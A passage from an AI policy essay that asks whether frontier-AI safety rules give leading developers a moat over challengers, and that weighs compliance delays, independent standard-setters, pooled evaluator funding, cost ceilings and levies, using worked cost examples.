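Weight security is harder to test this way. A few weeks of attempted break-ins cannot show how well a company would resist years of effort by a foreign intelligence service. The rule also doesn't help developers of open-weight models unless they can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, because users can remove a filter once they have the weights.

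### Waiting before a leader's safeguard binds others

A regulator could also wait before making other developers match a leader, since new safeguards often get cheaper. A rule that took effect at once would have made rivals match Anthropic's expensive 2025 misuse filter, while a delay of about a year might have let them adopt the much cheaper 2026 version instead.

A delay therefore weakens the second premise. It also weakens the fourth, that leaders can raise the benchmark to their advantage, because a leader would have to pay for an expensive measure long before its rivals did. If the rule applied only to safeguards that the leader was still using when the delay ended, a leader could drop a safeguard that proved useless before then without binding anyone to it.

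The compliance period should start when the leader publishes enough for others to copy the safeguard, or shares the details confidentially if publication would help attackers. Otherwise, if the period were twelve months, a leader could keep its method secret for eleven and leave challengers one month to reproduce it.

Delaying a requirement leaves protection weaker in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, a requirement cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.4%, so delaying it by six months would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk. A delay may be acceptable for a small improvement to a filter that already works well. It is much harder to defend for the first safeguard against a newly discovered danger, and the regulator could reasonably ask developers to hold back the affected models during the delay.

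The extensions in the FRONTIER Act would not help a company that was already covered when a leading company raised the benchmark. The 90-day extension begins when a developer becomes large enough to be covered, and the other extension delays changes to the thresholds until at least 180 days after publication.

### Independent standard-setters and pooled funding

The most direct way to remove the fourth premise is to let someone other than the leaders decide which safeguards become compulsory. Like Britain's workplace regulator, an AI regulator could evaluate each new safeguard before requiring it, checking whether it works and whether something cheaper would do. A leader could still propose a stricter standard by example, but could not impose it. The regulator could apply the same test to standards from the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

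The regulator would need engineers who understood frontier models well enough to disagree with the leading companies, and it would have to compete with those companies to hire them. If it relied on the companies' data and former employees, its decision would be only formally independent. It could also take so long to evaluate a safeguard that a new generation of models was released before it finished.

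An independent regulator is of little use if it has no power. A main complaint in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) is that, under Anthropic's leaked draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Such a law would avoid the moat, because a leading company would have no federal standards with which to burden its rivals, but it would give up much of the safety benefit.

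The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Challengers would save money, but the public would learn very little about their models from a lenient audit.

Anthropic's own June framework had better ideas. It suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common industry fund, and having government agencies rate them. Highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

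Suppose two leaders with $50 billion in revenue each and a challenger with $500 million each need a $720,000 audit. If they pay into the fund in proportion to revenue, the challenger pays about $11,000 of the $2.16 million total, which nearly eliminates one fixed cost. But the full fee was only 0.14% of the challenger's revenue, so pooled funding does little to weaken the second premise as a whole. The main benefit of pooling is that the evaluator no longer depends on the company it is judging.

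Leaders would provide almost all the money, so they should not control the fund. The law could set their contributions and give the spending decisions to a public body. To prevent long waits, the fund could also pay to train more evaluators and reserve some of their time for challengers. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers to hire their own verifiers but require a yearly government report on whether there were enough verifiers and what was keeping new ones from entering the market.

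### Limiting what a challenger has to pay

A cost ceiling directly addresses the second premise. The law could, for example, cap required safeguard spending at 5% of a developer's AI budget. Our challenger would then have to pay at most $20 million a year. Building a filter like Anthropic's would cost about $15 million by the earlier estimate, leaving $5 million for security staff. A team of 50 would cost $25 million, and a team of 250, $125 million.

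The ceiling would require the least spending on safeguards for the models that were cheapest to build. A lab that spent $50 million a year would have to spend only $2.5 million on safeguards, even if its model were as dangerous as a leading lab's. British regulators reject this kind of exception based on ability to pay.

A better version would limit a challenger's required spending on safeguards without letting it release a poorly protected model to everyone. Once it reached the limit, it could offer the model only to vetted customers until it could afford more safeguards. The public would stay fairly safe and the challenger could keep earning money, though it would lose the mass market to the leaders. That loss might be small for a company that sells mainly to banks and governments.

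The government could also pay whatever the safeguards cost above the ceiling. For our challenger, that would be $20 million in the first year with a team of 50, or $120 million with a team of 250. The third premise would then be false, even though the second would still be true, because the challenger would no longer have to leave the market over safeguards it couldn't afford. Officials would have to decide which companies deserved support, and some of the money would go to challengers that failed anyway. Paying for shared secure facilities might waste less, since other companies could still use them if a challenger failed.

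Leading developers, rather than taxpayers, could fund the subsidy through a levy. A levy of 0.2% on Anthropic's annual revenue would raise about $136 million, enough to cover the larger subsidy. If the levy rose whenever the leaders made the benchmark more expensive, a leader that tried to burden its rivals would have to pay much of their cost of complying. But a rising levy would also discourage leaders from adopting a costly safeguard that the public needed. A fixed rate would avoid that problem but do less to deter leaders from trying to burden their rivals.
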